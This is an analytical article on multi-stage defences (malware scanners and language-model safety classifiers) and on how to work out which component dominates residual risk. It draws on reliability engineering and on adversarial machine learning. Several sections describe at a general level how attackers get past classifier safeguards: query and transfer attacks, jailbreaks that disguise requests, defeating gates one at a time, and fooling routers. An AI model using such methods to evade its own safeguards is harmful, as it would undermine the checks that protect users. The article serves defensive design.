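# Which component dominates risk in multi-stage defences with learned classifiers

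## How multi-stage defences work and what adversarial inputs do to them

A multi-stage defence is a security system in which an input, such as an email attachment or a question to a chatbot, passes through several components before the system accepts it. Mail services, antivirus vendors and companies that run large language models all build defences this way. Some components follow fixed rules. A signature scanner, for example, searches a file for patterns that analysts have already found in malicious software. Others are classifiers, statistical models trained on labelled examples to separate harmful inputs from harmless ones. A learned classifier can catch harmful inputs that no one has written a rule for, but an attacker can usually find a small change to an input that changes how the classifier labels it. How much harm follows depends on where the classifier sits and what else the input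 has to get past.

Engineers call layered safeguards defence in depth, and often picture them with the Swiss cheese model, which the psychologist James Reason published in 1990. Each safeguard is a slice with holes, and harm gets through only where the holes line up. *STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth et al., 2025) applies defence in depth to language models and defines it strictly as a sequence of safeguards in which a harmful request must bypass every one. Many real systems have several layers but do not meet that definition.

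### Why defences have several components

Thorough detectors are slow and require a lot of computation. A large mail service scans billions of messages a day, and Nasr, Fratantonio and colleagues (2025) call it impractical to run the most advanced malware classifiers on every file in *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System*. The usual solution is to run a lightweight check on everything and the thorough detector on only a small remainder.

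In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) at Anthropic, the developer of the Claude language models, measured how much computation this saves. In one version of their defence, a small classifier checked every conversation and passed about 10% of them to a classifier roughly three times its size. This reduced computation by a factor of 5.4 compared with a single classifier that checked everything. The updated large classifier alone accounted for a factor of 3, so adding the small classifier contributed a little under 2. A later version replaced the small classifier with a linear probe, a very simple model that uses internal activations the guarded language model already computes. The probe passed on only 5.5% of traffic, and this version reduced computation by a further factor of about 8. A first stage of this kind can tolerate more false alarms because flagged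 conversations are checked again before any are refused.

Detectors also differ in what they miss. In *CloudAV*, Oberheide, Cooke and Jahanian (2008) ran ten commercial and free antivirus engines over malware that was at most a week old. A single engine caught 59.6% of it on average, two engines together caught 77.6%, and all ten caught 94.4%. The second engine added 18 percentage points, while the tenth added less than half a point. The samples came from honeypots, spam traps and similar collections, so the figures measure how well the engines covered ordinary malware, not how they would fare against someone who had tested a file on all ten beforehand.

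Using different kinds of detectors seems to matter more than using many. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 exchanges from people trying to break their defence. The scores of the probe and a separate classifier agreed less closely than those of two separate classifiers. Pairing a classifier with the probe also worked better than pairing it with another classifier, even though the probe had learned from the same kind of data.

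### Three arrangements

In a gate chain, a harmful input must pass every component. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes one such defence, built around a Claude model. An input classifier reads the user's prompt. The safety-trained language model may refuse to answer. If it does answer, an output classifier scores the text as it appears and cuts it off once the score crosses a threshold. A single prompt therefore has to look harmless to the input classifier, get the model to answer, and produce an answer that looks harmless to the output classifier.

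Sharma and colleagues replayed a sample of hostile prompts against partial versions of this chain. About 16% succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one with it. Adding the input classifier reduced the success rate to 2%, and adding the output classifier as well reduced it to 0.5%. The prompts were the same each time, so an attacker who adapted them to each combination of defences might get quite different numbers.

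A router instead decides which later detector examines an input. Gmail's malware scanner, for example, uses a file-type classifier called Magika to help send attachments to specialised scanners, such as one for PDF files or one for Windows programs. An attacker who gets past a preliminary signature check can either evade the right scanner or cause the router to choose the wrong one. If the router sends a malicious PDF to the wrong scanner, the PDF scanner can't detect it, however accurate that scanner is.

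The first stage of Cunningham and colleagues' two-stage defence also acts as a router, though people seldom describe it that way. It decides whether the second stage inspects a conversation, so a conversation it fails to flag goes through without further inspection. In the version with two classifiers, they allowed for this by setting the first threshold low enough to catch the vast majority of the attacks they already had. A router can give an attacker another way in, whereas an extra component in a chain of gates is one more obstacle.

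The remaining arrangement is a vote. CloudAV sent each file to ten antivirus engines and two behavioural engines, which run a program in isolation and record what it does. Administrators chose how many engines had to flag a file before the system blocked it. If blocking requires flags from t of n engines, an attacker must evade at least n − t + 1 of them. With a threshold of one, the attacker must evade every engine, so the vote is as strict as a gate chain.

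The choice of the threshold t matters a great deal with VirusTotal, a website that submits files to dozens of antivirus engines and reports how many flag each one. VirusTotal does not block files, but researchers use its counts to label them. According to *Enhancing Malware Fingerprinting through Analysis of Evasive Techniques* (2025), its 71 vendors frequently disagree, and most papers call a file malicious at two to four votes. *MH-1M* (2025), which describes a large collection of Android apps, recommends four after training a classifier on labels from several thresholds. At four votes, an attacker can ignore the three most sensitive engines but must still evade the other 68, which is much harder than evading one product. *Measuring and Explaining the Effects of Android App Transformations* (2025) says users combine engines because any single one is exposed to targeted attacks.

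### Adversarial examples and the attacker's access

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a trained model misclassifies it. If x is the original input and O(x) is the model's classification of it, the attacker looks for the smallest change δ such that O(x + δ) differs from O(x). The change must preserve what the input really is, so a picture of a cat still shows a cat and a password-stealing program still steals passwords. In its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning, the US standards agency NIST (2025) dates the first demonstrations against spam filters to 2004. Work on image-recognition networks in 2013 made the problem widely known.

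An attacker's options depend heavily on their access to the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which change to each part of the input would push the verdict furthest in the desired direction. Anyone can mount such an attack if the developer has published the model and the deployed version is the same.

An attacker without the parameters can use a transfer attack, which means building or borrowing a substitute model, attacking it with full access, and sending the result to the real system. This often works, because the decision boundaries of different models trained on the same task tend to overlap. The other option is a query attack, in which the attacker submits an input, observes the answer, adjusts the input and repeats. This search is easier if the system returns a numerical score rather than only a verdict. NIST reports that recent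 techniques typically need fewer than a thousand queries. Against a multi-stage defence, a bare refusal gives the attacker less information, since it need not reveal which component was responsible. If the system does reveal this, the attacker can work through the components one at a time.

These categories describe the attacker's access. They don't cover whether the attacker also knows what defence is in place and has designed the attack around it. Researchers call someone who does this an adaptive attacker. A defence that has faced only old, fixed attacks has been tested only weakly.

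Outside image recognition, attackers must also keep the altered input working. A malware classifier typically converts a program into a list of numerical features. Working out which numbers to change is fairly easy, but producing a working program with those numbers is much harder. *How to Train your Antivirus* (2024) explains that no general procedure turns features back into a program, and that an edit that fixes one feature may disturb others or break the malware. Automation can overcome this difficulty. *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space* (Pierazzi et al., 2019) sets out the conditions under which attacks that produce working inputs exist, and presents one that took less than two minutes on average to turn a malicious Android app into a variant that evaded a hardened classifier.

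The equivalent requirement for a prompt is that the answer be useful. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that scatter a request across a longer text and disguise the reply. Claude Opus 4 normally scored 74.2% on GPQA Diamond, a set of hard science questions, but its score dropped to 32.3% under one attack and 49% under the other. Evading the classifiers thus made the model considerably less capable. The gap between the two attacks is still worrying, because it suggests that a patient attacker could find disguises that reduce the model's performance less.

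Researchers often report how much of the input an attack had to change, in pixels, words or bytes. This makes sense for images, because a person would notice a heavily altered picture, but nobody inspects a program byte by byte. Nasr and colleagues point out that malware with a thousand altered bytes is still malware if it runs, and that an attacker can rewrite a comment in a web page at any length without changing what the visitor sees. They still count bytes, because the count lets them compare defences and a very small number is a sign of a fragile model. But the count is a poor guide to the hours or money an attacker would spend. Even measures closer to effort can disagree. In tests by Cunningham and colleagues, attackers found serious flaws in the two-classifier defence at almost the same rate per thousand queries as in the single classifier it replaced, but they found them in less time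 on average.

A decade of work has produced no general defence against adversarial inputs. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, a paper published in 2026 by the machine-learning conference ICML, argue that even the "toy" version of the problem, resistance to tiny changes in an image, remains largely unsolved, and that language models have made matters worse. Nasr and colleagues agree that no defence has eliminated the weakness, although the two papers share an author, Nicholas Carlini, so their agreement is not fully independent. NIST reaches a similar view from a wider survey. It lists three families of defence that have held up comparatively well, including adversarial training, which adds correctly labelled adversarial examples to the training data, but notes that all of them reduce accuracy or need a lot of computing. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible,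 and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) reports that adaptive attacks have broken more than 50 published defences. *Auto-ART* (2026) reports steady progress on standard benchmarks, but also robustness claims that still fail under stronger attacks.

### Attack success and false alarms

Two numbers describe how a defence performs. The attack success rate is the share of attempts, or of harmful goals, on which an attack succeeds. The false-alarm rate, also called the false-refusal rate for language models, is the share of harmless inputs that the defence blocks.

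An attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how it was measured. For Claude models with safety training but no classifiers, Sharma and colleagues report a rate of about 14% in the replay of hostile prompts described above and 86% on a separate set of synthetic attacks. The difference comes largely from the prompts. Many in the replay had drifted so far from the original harmful question that they seldom worked even on a model without safety training, whereas the researchers had filtered the synthetic set to keep only prompts that did work on such a model. The rate also depends on how successes are counted. McKenzie and colleagues, for example, give some attacks 40 tries at each harmful request and record a success if any try gets through.

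A defender can always lower the attack success rate by accepting more false alarms. Most classifiers produce a score, and the defender picks the threshold above which the system blocks. Lowering the threshold blocks more attacks but also more innocent users. Rando and colleagues observe that, at the extreme, a model that refuses every request is perfectly safe but useless. Requiring fewer objections in a vote makes the same trade-off as lowering the threshold.

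A robustness figure means little without a false-alarm rate next to it. The early Constitutional Classifiers prototype withstood more than 3,000 hours of paid attempts to break it, but it refused about 44% of the traffic on Anthropic's chat service. The later version added only 0.38 percentage points to refusals, but it had faced automated attacks rather than the same human campaign. McKenzie and colleagues adjust every defence to refuse 15% of harmless queries before comparing them. They admit that this rate is far too high for most real uses, and chose it to favour the defender.

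A better classifier can improve the trade-off between blocked attacks and false alarms by blocking more attacks at the same false-alarm rate. Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system refused 0.05% of production traffic and that testers found one serious flaw in an estimated 1,736 hours of attacks. The company was measuring its own product, but both figures describe the same system. In a million conversations, a rate of 0.05% means 500 refusals, whereas an increase of 0.38 percentage points would mean 3,800 additional refusals.

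Improving a classifier takes engineering time, computing power and training data, and no defender has enough of these to improve every component at once. Money spent on a specialised scanner is largely wasted if attackers can steer their files away from it, and a stricter input classifier may do little if the output classifier already stops the same attacks. A defender with a limited budget therefore has to decide which component to improve against a particular kind of attacker.

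## When the weakest component decides the security of the whole

A gate chain is at least as secure as its strongest component, so the saying that a system is only as strong as its weakest part is false for gate chains. Call the share of harmful inputs that get past a component its breach rate. An input that gets past the whole chain has got past every component, including the strongest, so the residual risk can never exceed the strongest component's breach rate. If one gate lets through 1% of attacks and another lets through 90% of the same attacks, the two together let through at most 1%. Improving the weakest component is therefore not always the best use of a limited budget.

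The gap between the residual risk and that ceiling depends on whether the components fail on the same inputs. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives the two extremes for ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten. All ten fail together once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if their failures always coincide, in which case nine of the safeguards add no protection.

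The saying that a defence is only as strong as its weakest component is closer to true under four conditions. The attacker may be able to choose a route that avoids the strong components. An error in one component may stop the input from reaching another. The components may all depend on something that can fail. Or the attacker may be able to defeat the components one at a time, in which case the weaker gates add very little protection.

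### The residual risk of two gates

Let p1 and p2 be the breach rates of two gates, and let R be the residual risk, the probability that a harmful input gets past both. If the gates failed independently, R would be p1·p2. The difference, R − p1·p2, is the covariance of the two failures. Dividing it by the standard deviations of the two failures, √(p1(1 − p1)) and √(p2(1 − p2)), gives the breach correlation φ. Rearranging gives

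R = p1·p2 + φ·√(p1(1 − p1)·p2(1 − p2))

*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (Alotaibi and Ahmed, 2026) uses this formula for safeguards around language models. The formula requires no theory of how attackers behave and is exact for any two gates that judge the same inputs.

Suppose p1 is 0.1 and p2 is 0.2. The product is 0.02 and the square root is 0.12, so R = 0.02 + 0.12φ.

| Breach correlation φ | Residual risk | Share of inputs past the first gate that also pass the second | Average number of random tries before one succeeds |
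|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.02 | 20% | 50 |
| 0.4 | 0.068 | 68% | about 15 |
| 0.667 | 0.10 | 100% | 10 |

If the gates fail independently, the second gate reduces the risk from 0.1 to 0.02. If their failures have a correlation of 0.4, it reduces the risk only to about 0.07. At a correlation of 0.667, everything that passes the first gate also passes the second, so the second gate does not reduce the risk.

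In this example φ cannot go above 0.667. A correlation of 1 would require both gates to miss exactly the same attacks, but the second misses twice as many as the first. If p1 is the smaller breach rate, the maximum φ is √(p1(1 − p2) / (p2(1 − p1))). A φ of 0.6 may look moderate when it is close to the worst possible case, which is why Alotaibi and Ahmed warn against comparing the correlations of pairs with different breach rates. They also point out that when the correlation is positive, the second gate still helps if it stops anything the first one misses. At φ = 0.4, it lowers the breach rate from 0.1 to 0.068.

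### Why separate components fail together

The classic evidence that failures coincide comes from software that was not under attack. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and the system uses the majority's answer. The expected gain in reliability depends on the versions failing independently. Knight and Leveson tested that assumption in their 1986 paper *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an anti-missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 random tests to enter the experiment and was then run on a million more.

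Six of the programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But two or more programs failed together on 1,255 tests, when independent failures at their individual rates would have produced only about 126 such tests. On two tests, eight programs failed at once.

The failures of one pair of versions overlapped as much as possible. In a million tests, a program from the University of Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from the University of California at Irvine failed on all of those tests and 613 others. A system that failed only when both did would have failed 323 times, as often as the better program alone. If their failures had been independent, the two would have failed together about once in three million tests. The correlation between their failures is only 0.59, even though that is the highest value their failure rates allow.

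About half of the faults that Knight and Leveson found involved two or more programs. Four programmers, for example, compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. The instructors had told the students not to discuss the project, but in questionnaires the students named much the same parts of the problem as difficult. Some supporters of N-version programming disputed the study. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson accused them of describing it inaccurately. The original claim covered only one small program, and Knight and Leveson accepted that several versions might still be useful, though less so than a calculation that assumes independence would suggest.

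Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, argue that experiments cannot justify the independence assumption when the required failure rates are extremely low, and that the other arguments for it are too weak to make up for this. A figure such as one in ten billion therefore comes from assuming independence, and nobody could check it by experiment.

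Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already published an explanation in 1985: some inputs are hard for everyone. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, apply the idea to intrusion detectors, programs that watch a network for signs of attack. For each possible attack x, detector A has a probability θA(x) of missing it, and detector B has a probability θB(x). Let QA and QB be the averages of these probabilities over all the attacks that arrive. Then

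P(both miss) = QA·QB + cov(θA, θB)

The covariance between two gates' miss rates is positive when the attacks that one gate tends to miss are also the ones that the other tends to miss. This can happen even if the gates fail independently on each attack. Suppose a fifth of attacks are hard to detect. Gate 1 misses 40% of these and 2.5% of the rest, for an average of 10%. Gate 2 misses 80% of the hard attacks and 5% of the rest, for an average of 20%. Then 6.5% of all attacks get past both gates, more than three times the 2% you get by multiplying the averages.

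Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller extended the theory in 1989 to versions that developers deliberately build by different methods. Inputs that are hard for one method may be easy for another. The covariance can then be negative, and two such versions can fail together less often than independent ones would. Littlewood and Strigini conclude that the two best detectors on the market are not necessarily the best pair. A designer should measure each detector by type of attack and choose two with complementary weaknesses. If gate 1 fails only against one type and gate 2 only against another, no attack gets past both, whatever the gates' average breach rates.

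Averages are especially misleading in security because the attacker chooses which attacks to send. In the example with hard and easy attacks, an attacker who sends only the hard ones increases the residual risk from 0.065 to 0.32. This is still below the ceiling, because the stronger gate's breach rate against hard attacks is 0.4 rather than 0.1. But a defender who measured both gates on a mixed collection would expect a much lower risk. With complementary gates, the attacker gains nothing by changing the mix, which is a strong argument for using them.

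Two recent studies repeated the independence test on programs written by AI. Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, gave the specification from the 1986 experiment to 69 combinations of coding agent, model and programming language. Of the resulting programs, 48 passed the same kind of 200-test screen. In a million tests, two or more of them failed together 429 times, against an expected 115. Most of the faulty programs drew the circle that passes through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains them. Changing the programming language often did not change which inputs a program failed on.

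Voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single version to 131 for a majority vote of three versions. But one program failed 10,469 times, which accounts for more than half of the single-version average. The other 47 averaged about 173 failures, so voting did much more to contain one bad program than to correct the mistakes that many programs shared.

*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested twelve language models, mostly small or older ones, on a wider range of tasks, 224 programming problems. An average of 66% of pairs of solutions failed together significantly more often than chance would predict on ordinary inputs, and 72% did on edge cases, such as the largest input a problem allows. A majority vote of three solutions achieved only 43% of the improvement in reliability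 that independence would have brought, and 27% if all three came from the same model. This experiment had no attackers either, but the higher rate on edge cases is discouraging because attackers look for unusual inputs.

### Attackers choose the cheapest route

In the cases so far, every attack has had to pass every gate, but many systems have more than one way in. If a mail service perfects its scanner for PDF files, an attacker can still send a Word document or a link to a file stored elsewhere.

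A simple model assigns each route the effort it requires and assumes that the attacker takes the easiest. Suppose that three routes to the same goal require 10, 40 and 100 units of effort, so the attacker takes the first. If the defender raises that route to 200, the attacker switches to the second, which requires 40. Adding 190 units to the first route therefore makes the attack only 30 units harder, the same gain as raising that route to 40. To make the attack require 100 units, the defender would have to raise both of the easier routes to at least 100.

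The value of those 30 units depends on what the attacker stands to gain. An attacker who expects to gain 30 from a successful attack gives up when the cost rises from 10 to 40, while one who expects to gain 50 carries on with a smaller profit. The same improvement can therefore stop casual attackers and have almost no effect on well-funded ones.

Economists analysed such systems before computer security became a major concern. In his 1983 article *From Weakest-Link to Best-Shot*, Jack Hirshleifer imagined an island on which each citizen builds a stretch of sea wall. The lowest stretch determines whether the island floods, so extra height anywhere else adds no protection. In his opposite case, a ring of missile batteries around a city fires at one incoming missile, and only the best shot matters. A system with several routes resembles the sea wall, while a gate chain is closer to the missile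 batteries, though it can do better than its best gate if the gates fail on different inputs.

Hal Varian's *System Reliability and Free Riding* (2004) analyses both cases, and a third in which everyone's efforts add up, for computer systems where different people are responsible for different parts. In the weakest-link case, the person with the least to gain from effort, relative to its cost, sets the level of security for everybody. This can easily happen inside a company if the team that maintains an obscure file scanner has little reason to care about the mail service as a whole.

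The example with three routes assumes that the defender knows what each one costs the attacker. Rainer Böhme and Tyler Moore dropped that assumption in *The Iterated Weakest Link* (2009). In their model, the attacker repeatedly finds the cheapest route, and the defender is unsure which route that is but learns from the attacks. Leaving some weaknesses alone until attacks reveal which ones matter can then be rational. Waiting makes sense for spam or petty fraud, where each loss is small and the defender gets many chances to learn, but not where one successful attack would be catastrophic.

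### Misdirected inputs and shared parts

A weak component can also do damage by keeping inputs away from a strong one. Suppose the correct scanner for a file type misses 1% of malicious files and the wrong scanner misses 90%. If an attacker can make the router choose the wrong scanner half the time, 45.5% of malicious files get through. Halving the correct scanner's miss rate would reduce this only to 45.25%, while halving the misrouting rate would reduce it to 23.25%.

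Littlewood and Strigini describe a related problem with groups of servers that can stand in for one another. Normally the service continues as long as one server works. But if an attacker can take over a single server and use it to corrupt the others, each additional server gives the attacker another way in. The group is then what engineers call a series system, which fails if any part fails, so it is only as secure as its weakest server.

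Components can also share a part that doesn't appear on the diagram as a gate, such as a software library that both scanners use to open files. In the earlier example, the two gates had breach rates of 0.1 and 0.2 and failed independently. If 5% of attacks now crash a shared library and so get past both gates, the residual risk rises from 0.02 to 0.05 + 0.95 × 0.02, or 0.069. Making the second gate perfect in every other respect would still leave a risk of 0.05, so the library is the weakest component, even though neither gate looks weak when examined alone.

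How much a shared part matters depends on the attack. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of the internet's root name servers, which help computers find websites and numbered 13 when they wrote. Physically destroying all of them, or guessing a separate, well-chosen password for each, would take an attacker nearly 13 times the effort required for one. But an attacker who found the same back door in all of them would need hardly any additional effort. Spreading servers around the world protects against fires and bombs, but not against a bug in software they all run.

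Machine-learning components may fail together because they share training data. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, applies the theory of coincident failure to an AI model that writes software and another that checks it. Ghanem argues that choosing models from different vendors does not guarantee independence, because both may have learned the same blind spots from the same public code. To test for this, he proposes comparing how often the checker misses the first model's flaws with how often it misses flaws from other sources. He reports no new experiment, but the studies of AI-written programs are consistent with his argument.

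### Defeating gates one at a time

An attacker's effort depends on whether the gates can be attacked separately. Suppose a random variation of a harmful input has a 1 in 100 chance of passing each of two gates, and the gates fail independently. An attacker who learns only whether the whole attempt succeeded has to find a variation that passes both gates at once, which takes 10,000 tries on average.

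If the attacker can tell which gate blocked an attempt, and can keep whatever defeated the first gate while varying the rest of the input, getting past both gates takes about 200 tries, 100 for each. An attacker who had to search for a way past both gates at once would have only a 2% chance of success in 200 tries. Adding a third gate of the same strength would raise the number of tries to 300 if the attacker could defeat the gates one at a time, and to a million if the attacker had to defeat them all at once.

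These figures depend on strong assumptions. Each try is an independent draw and takes the same effort, and the defender doesn't notice or respond to the failures. If the two gates failed on exactly the same inputs, even the joint search would take only 100 tries. The separate searches also require that the part of the attack that defeats the second gate doesn't undo the part that defeated the first. Real attacks probably fall somewhere in between. A disguise that gets a prompt past an input filter may also confuse the language model, which forces the attacker to solve both problems together. However, McKenzie and colleagues broke a set of language-model safeguards stage by stage.

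Separate searches also reduce the value of a weak gate. Suppose one gate takes 10 tries to defeat and another takes 1,000. In a joint search, the weak gate multiplies the attacker's work by ten, from 1,000 tries to 10,000. If the attacker can search for a way past each gate separately, the weak gate adds only 10 tries, for a total of 1,010. The system is still at least as hard to defeat as the strong gate alone, but the weak gate adds little protection. The defender might gain more by hiding which gate blocked an input than by improving either gate.

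### What the calculations leave out

Some security engineers object to using probabilities at all, because attackers act deliberately. Littlewood and Strigini reply that the system's owner still doesn't know when or how the next new attack will come, and that probability is the right tool for that uncertainty. They admit the numbers will be rough. A company might estimate the rate of ordinary vandalism from past data, but can hardly do so for a single attack by a hostile government. Even so, designers often need to know only that one design beats another, and rough numbers can be enough to show this over a wide range of assumptions.

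The two-gate formula assumes that both gates judge the same input, but in a real chain the first gate may alter the input before it reaches the second. Alotaibi and Ahmed also point out that when gates are tested separately, an attacker usually develops a different input for each, and an input that defeats one may fail against the other. Very few inputs may get past every gate, even if each gate is easy to defeat on its own. For these reasons, they conclude that separate tests cannot predict how the assembled defence will perform and may either overestimate or underestimate its security.

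The formula also ignores harmless inputs. If two gates each block 1% of them, the chain may block between 1% and 2%, depending on how much the false alarms overlap. Overlap among false alarms is desirable, although overlap among missed attacks makes a second gate less useful. A gate that stops few additional attacks but raises many new false alarms may not be worth keeping.

The effort a route requires in the cheapest-route model can also fall once someone has found it. Littlewood and Strigini note that once intruders discover a hole, they may exploit it heavily until someone closes it. A route that took 40 units of effort to find may take almost none to use again, and the person who found it can sell or publish the method. The model therefore describes the search for a new weakness better than the attacks that follow, when the speed of repair may matter more than the original effort.

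## How to calculate which component contributes most to risk

Engineers who assess nuclear plants and other complex machinery have several formulas for ranking components by their effect on system risk. The rankings can disagree, because some formulas measure how much improving a component would reduce risk and others measure how much its failure would increase risk. The same formulas work for a multi-stage defence if "failure" means letting a harmful input pass or, for a router, sending it to the wrong detector.

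### Measures from reliability engineering

Most of the measures that Haugen and Rausand define in *Importance of Basic Events* need only the residual risk R, the risk R_fail if the component always failed, and the risk R_perfect if it never failed. In the table, q is the component's failure rate.

| Measure | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Birnbaum importance | ∂R/∂q = R_fail − R_perfect | Change in risk per unit change in the component's failure rate |
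| Improvement potential | R − R_perfect | Risk that a perfect component would remove |
| Risk reduction worth | R / R_perfect | Factor by which risk would fall if the component were perfect |
| Risk achievement worth | R_fail / R | Factor by which risk would rise if the component always failed |
| Fussell–Vesely importance | P(a minimal cut set containing the component has failed, given that the system has failed) | Share of system failures in which the component plays a part |

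A minimal cut set is a group of failures that together bring the system down, but would not if any one of them were removed. The first formula follows from the risk R = q·R_fail + (1 − q)·R_perfect, which holds if the component fails independently of the others. The improvement potential is the Birnbaum importance multiplied by q.

The two independent gates from the previous section miss 10% and 20% of attacks, leaving a residual risk of 0.02. The first gate has a Birnbaum importance of 0.2 and the second 0.1, so cutting the first gate's miss rate by one percentage point reduces the risk twice as much as cutting the second's by one point. The better gate has the higher importance because one point is a tenth of its misses but only a twentieth of the second gate's. Halving either miss rate halves the risk.

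Three of the other measures give these gates equal scores. If either gate were perfect, the risk would be zero, so both have the same improvement potential and an infinite risk reduction worth. Both also have a Fussell–Vesely importance of 1, because every successful attack needs both gates to fail. Only risk achievement worth differs, since losing the first gate would multiply the risk by 10 and losing the second would multiply it by 5. Measures that assume a perfect component are therefore of little use for ranking the gates in a chain, where a designer has to compare achievable improvements.

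*Measures of Risk Importance and Their Applications* (Vesely, Davis and colleagues, 1983) recommends risk reduction worth for deciding what to improve and risk achievement worth for deciding what to maintain. We identify the dominant component to decide what to improve, so the relevant measures are risk reduction worth and improvement potential. These two always rank components in the same order, because R is the same for every component.

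### A router under two kinds of traffic

The following example uses invented numbers. A specialist scanner misses 5% of the harmful files it receives, while the wrong scanner misses 90%. The router sends a harmful file to the wrong scanner with probability r. The residual risk is

R = (1 − r)·0.05 + r·0.90

For ordinary malware, whose authors have not tried to fool the router, r is 0.02, but r is 0.90 when an attacker has learned to fool it.

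| | Ordinary malware, r = 0.02 | Attack on the router, r = 0.90 |
|---|---|---|
| Residual risk | 0.067 | 0.815 |
| Saving from a perfect router | 0.017 | 0.765 |
| Saving from a perfect specialist | 0.049 | 0.005 |
| Birnbaum importance of the router | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Birnbaum importance of the specialist | 0.98 | 0.10 |
| Risk achievement worth of the router | 13.4 | 1.10 |
| Risk achievement worth of the specialist | 14.9 | 1.12 |

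Against ordinary malware, a perfect specialist would reduce risk almost three times as much as a perfect router, but under attack, a perfect router would reduce it about 150 times as much as a perfect specialist. The scanners are identical in both cases, so which component contributes most to risk depends on the attacker as well as the system.

The router's Birnbaum importance is 0.85 in both columns, because r does not appear in the formula. Haugen and Rausand mention this as a possible weakness of the measure. Risk achievement worth is even less helpful here. The router's value under attack is only 1.10, because the router already fails so often that it can hardly get worse. Fussell–Vesely importance reflects the change much better. Misrouted files make up 27% of the harmful files that get through in the first case and more than 99% in the second.

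The router contributes more to risk than the specialist once the misrouting rate r exceeds about 5.6%, because a perfect router would reduce risk by 0.85r and a perfect specialist would reduce it by 0.05(1 − r). If a small group of attackers gets 90% of its files misrouted and everyone else gets 2%, the average passes 5.6% when that group sends about 4% of the harmful files. A defender who estimated r from last year's malware could easily miss this. The average also counts every file equally, although a file from a skilled attacker may do far more damage than a typical one.

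A perfect router is unrealistic, but a partial improvement may be enough to matter. Reducing the attacker's misrouting rate from 0.90 to 0.20 would lower the risk from 0.815 to 0.22, while perfecting the specialist would lower it by only 0.005. The remaining risk would still be more than three times the risk from ordinary malware.

The comparison leaves out the scanner that a misrouted file reaches. Making that scanner perfect would save 0.81 under attack, slightly more than a perfect router. But a scanner that caught everything outside its own speciality would make routing unnecessary, so this amounts to a different design. It does suggest sending doubtful files to several scanners as another remedy. An analyst could count that as improving the router or the scanners, depending on how they divide up the system. *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (2021) treats the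 level of detail as a decision to make before choosing a measure.

### Dividing the credit

Improvement potentials don't add up to anything meaningful. With the two gates, perfecting either one would remove all of the risk, so each would deserve full credit. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids this. Let v(S) be the share of harmful inputs that a set of components S stops. A component's Shapley value is the average of what it adds, taken over every order in which someone could install the n components:

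φ_i = Σ |S|!(n − |S| − 1)!/n! · [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all sets S that don't include component i.

For the two gates, v is 0.90 for the first alone, 0.80 for the second alone and 0.98 for both. The first gate adds 0.90 if it is counted first and 0.18 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.54. The second gate adds 0.80 if it is counted first and 0.08 if it is counted second, for an average of 0.44. The two shares add up to the total protection of 0.98.

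*Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) lists the four conditions that only this division satisfies. The shares must add up to the total. Two components that contribute equally to every set must receive equal shares, and a component that never contributes must receive nothing. If an analyst adds two games, such as one for each type of attack, each component's shares must add as well.

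These conditions concern fairness, not usefulness to a buyer. If two gates miss the same 10% of attacks, each has a Shapley value of 0.45, yet the defender could remove either one without loss. *How Jailbreak Attacks Inform Safety Alignment* (2026) uses Shapley values to credit attacks, rather than defences, for helping to make a language model safer. It treats choosing a set of attacks on a limited budget as a separate problem from ranking them one by one. The calculation also requires a lot of testing, because seven components form 128 possible combinations and a tester would have to attack each one.

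A simpler way to assign credit is to count which component blocked each input, but the result depends heavily on the test. In *0%, 45%, or 99%*, Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026) tested a guard, a classifier that screens requests before they reach a language model, in front of two models that can also refuse requests. When the attacker disguised requests as text puzzles, the guard blocked 28 to 30 out of 100 and the models refused another 34 to 44, so the guard produced 41–45% of the refusals. When the attacker put the request into an image, the guard produced none of the refusals because it reads only text. Its share rose to 99% when the researchers let it read the plain request behind the disguise, which no deployed guard could do. A guard at the front also gets credit for stopping requests that the model would have refused anyway, and Zhang and colleagues warn that these shares of refusals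 do not measure the harm that the guard prevented.

### What a component adds to the others

A buyer deciding whether to add a component needs its added coverage, the harmful inputs it catches that the rest of the system lets through. If the existing defence has a breach rate of p1, Alotaibi and Ahmed give the reduction in risk from adding a second component as

p1·(1 − P(second misses | first misses))

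In the formula, the reduction in risk from adding a second component depends on the share it catches of the attacks that the existing defence misses, not on its overall accuracy. Suppose the existing defence misses 10% of attacks. One product catches 90% of all attacks but 20% of those the existing defence misses. Another catches 50% of all attacks but 60% of the missed ones. Adding the first product would reduce the risk from 0.10 to 0.08, while adding the second instead would reduce it to 0.04. *ALDR* (2011), by Nathaniel Boggs and Salvatore Stolfo, similarly notes that a commercial product with good test results can be completely redundant once installed beside others.

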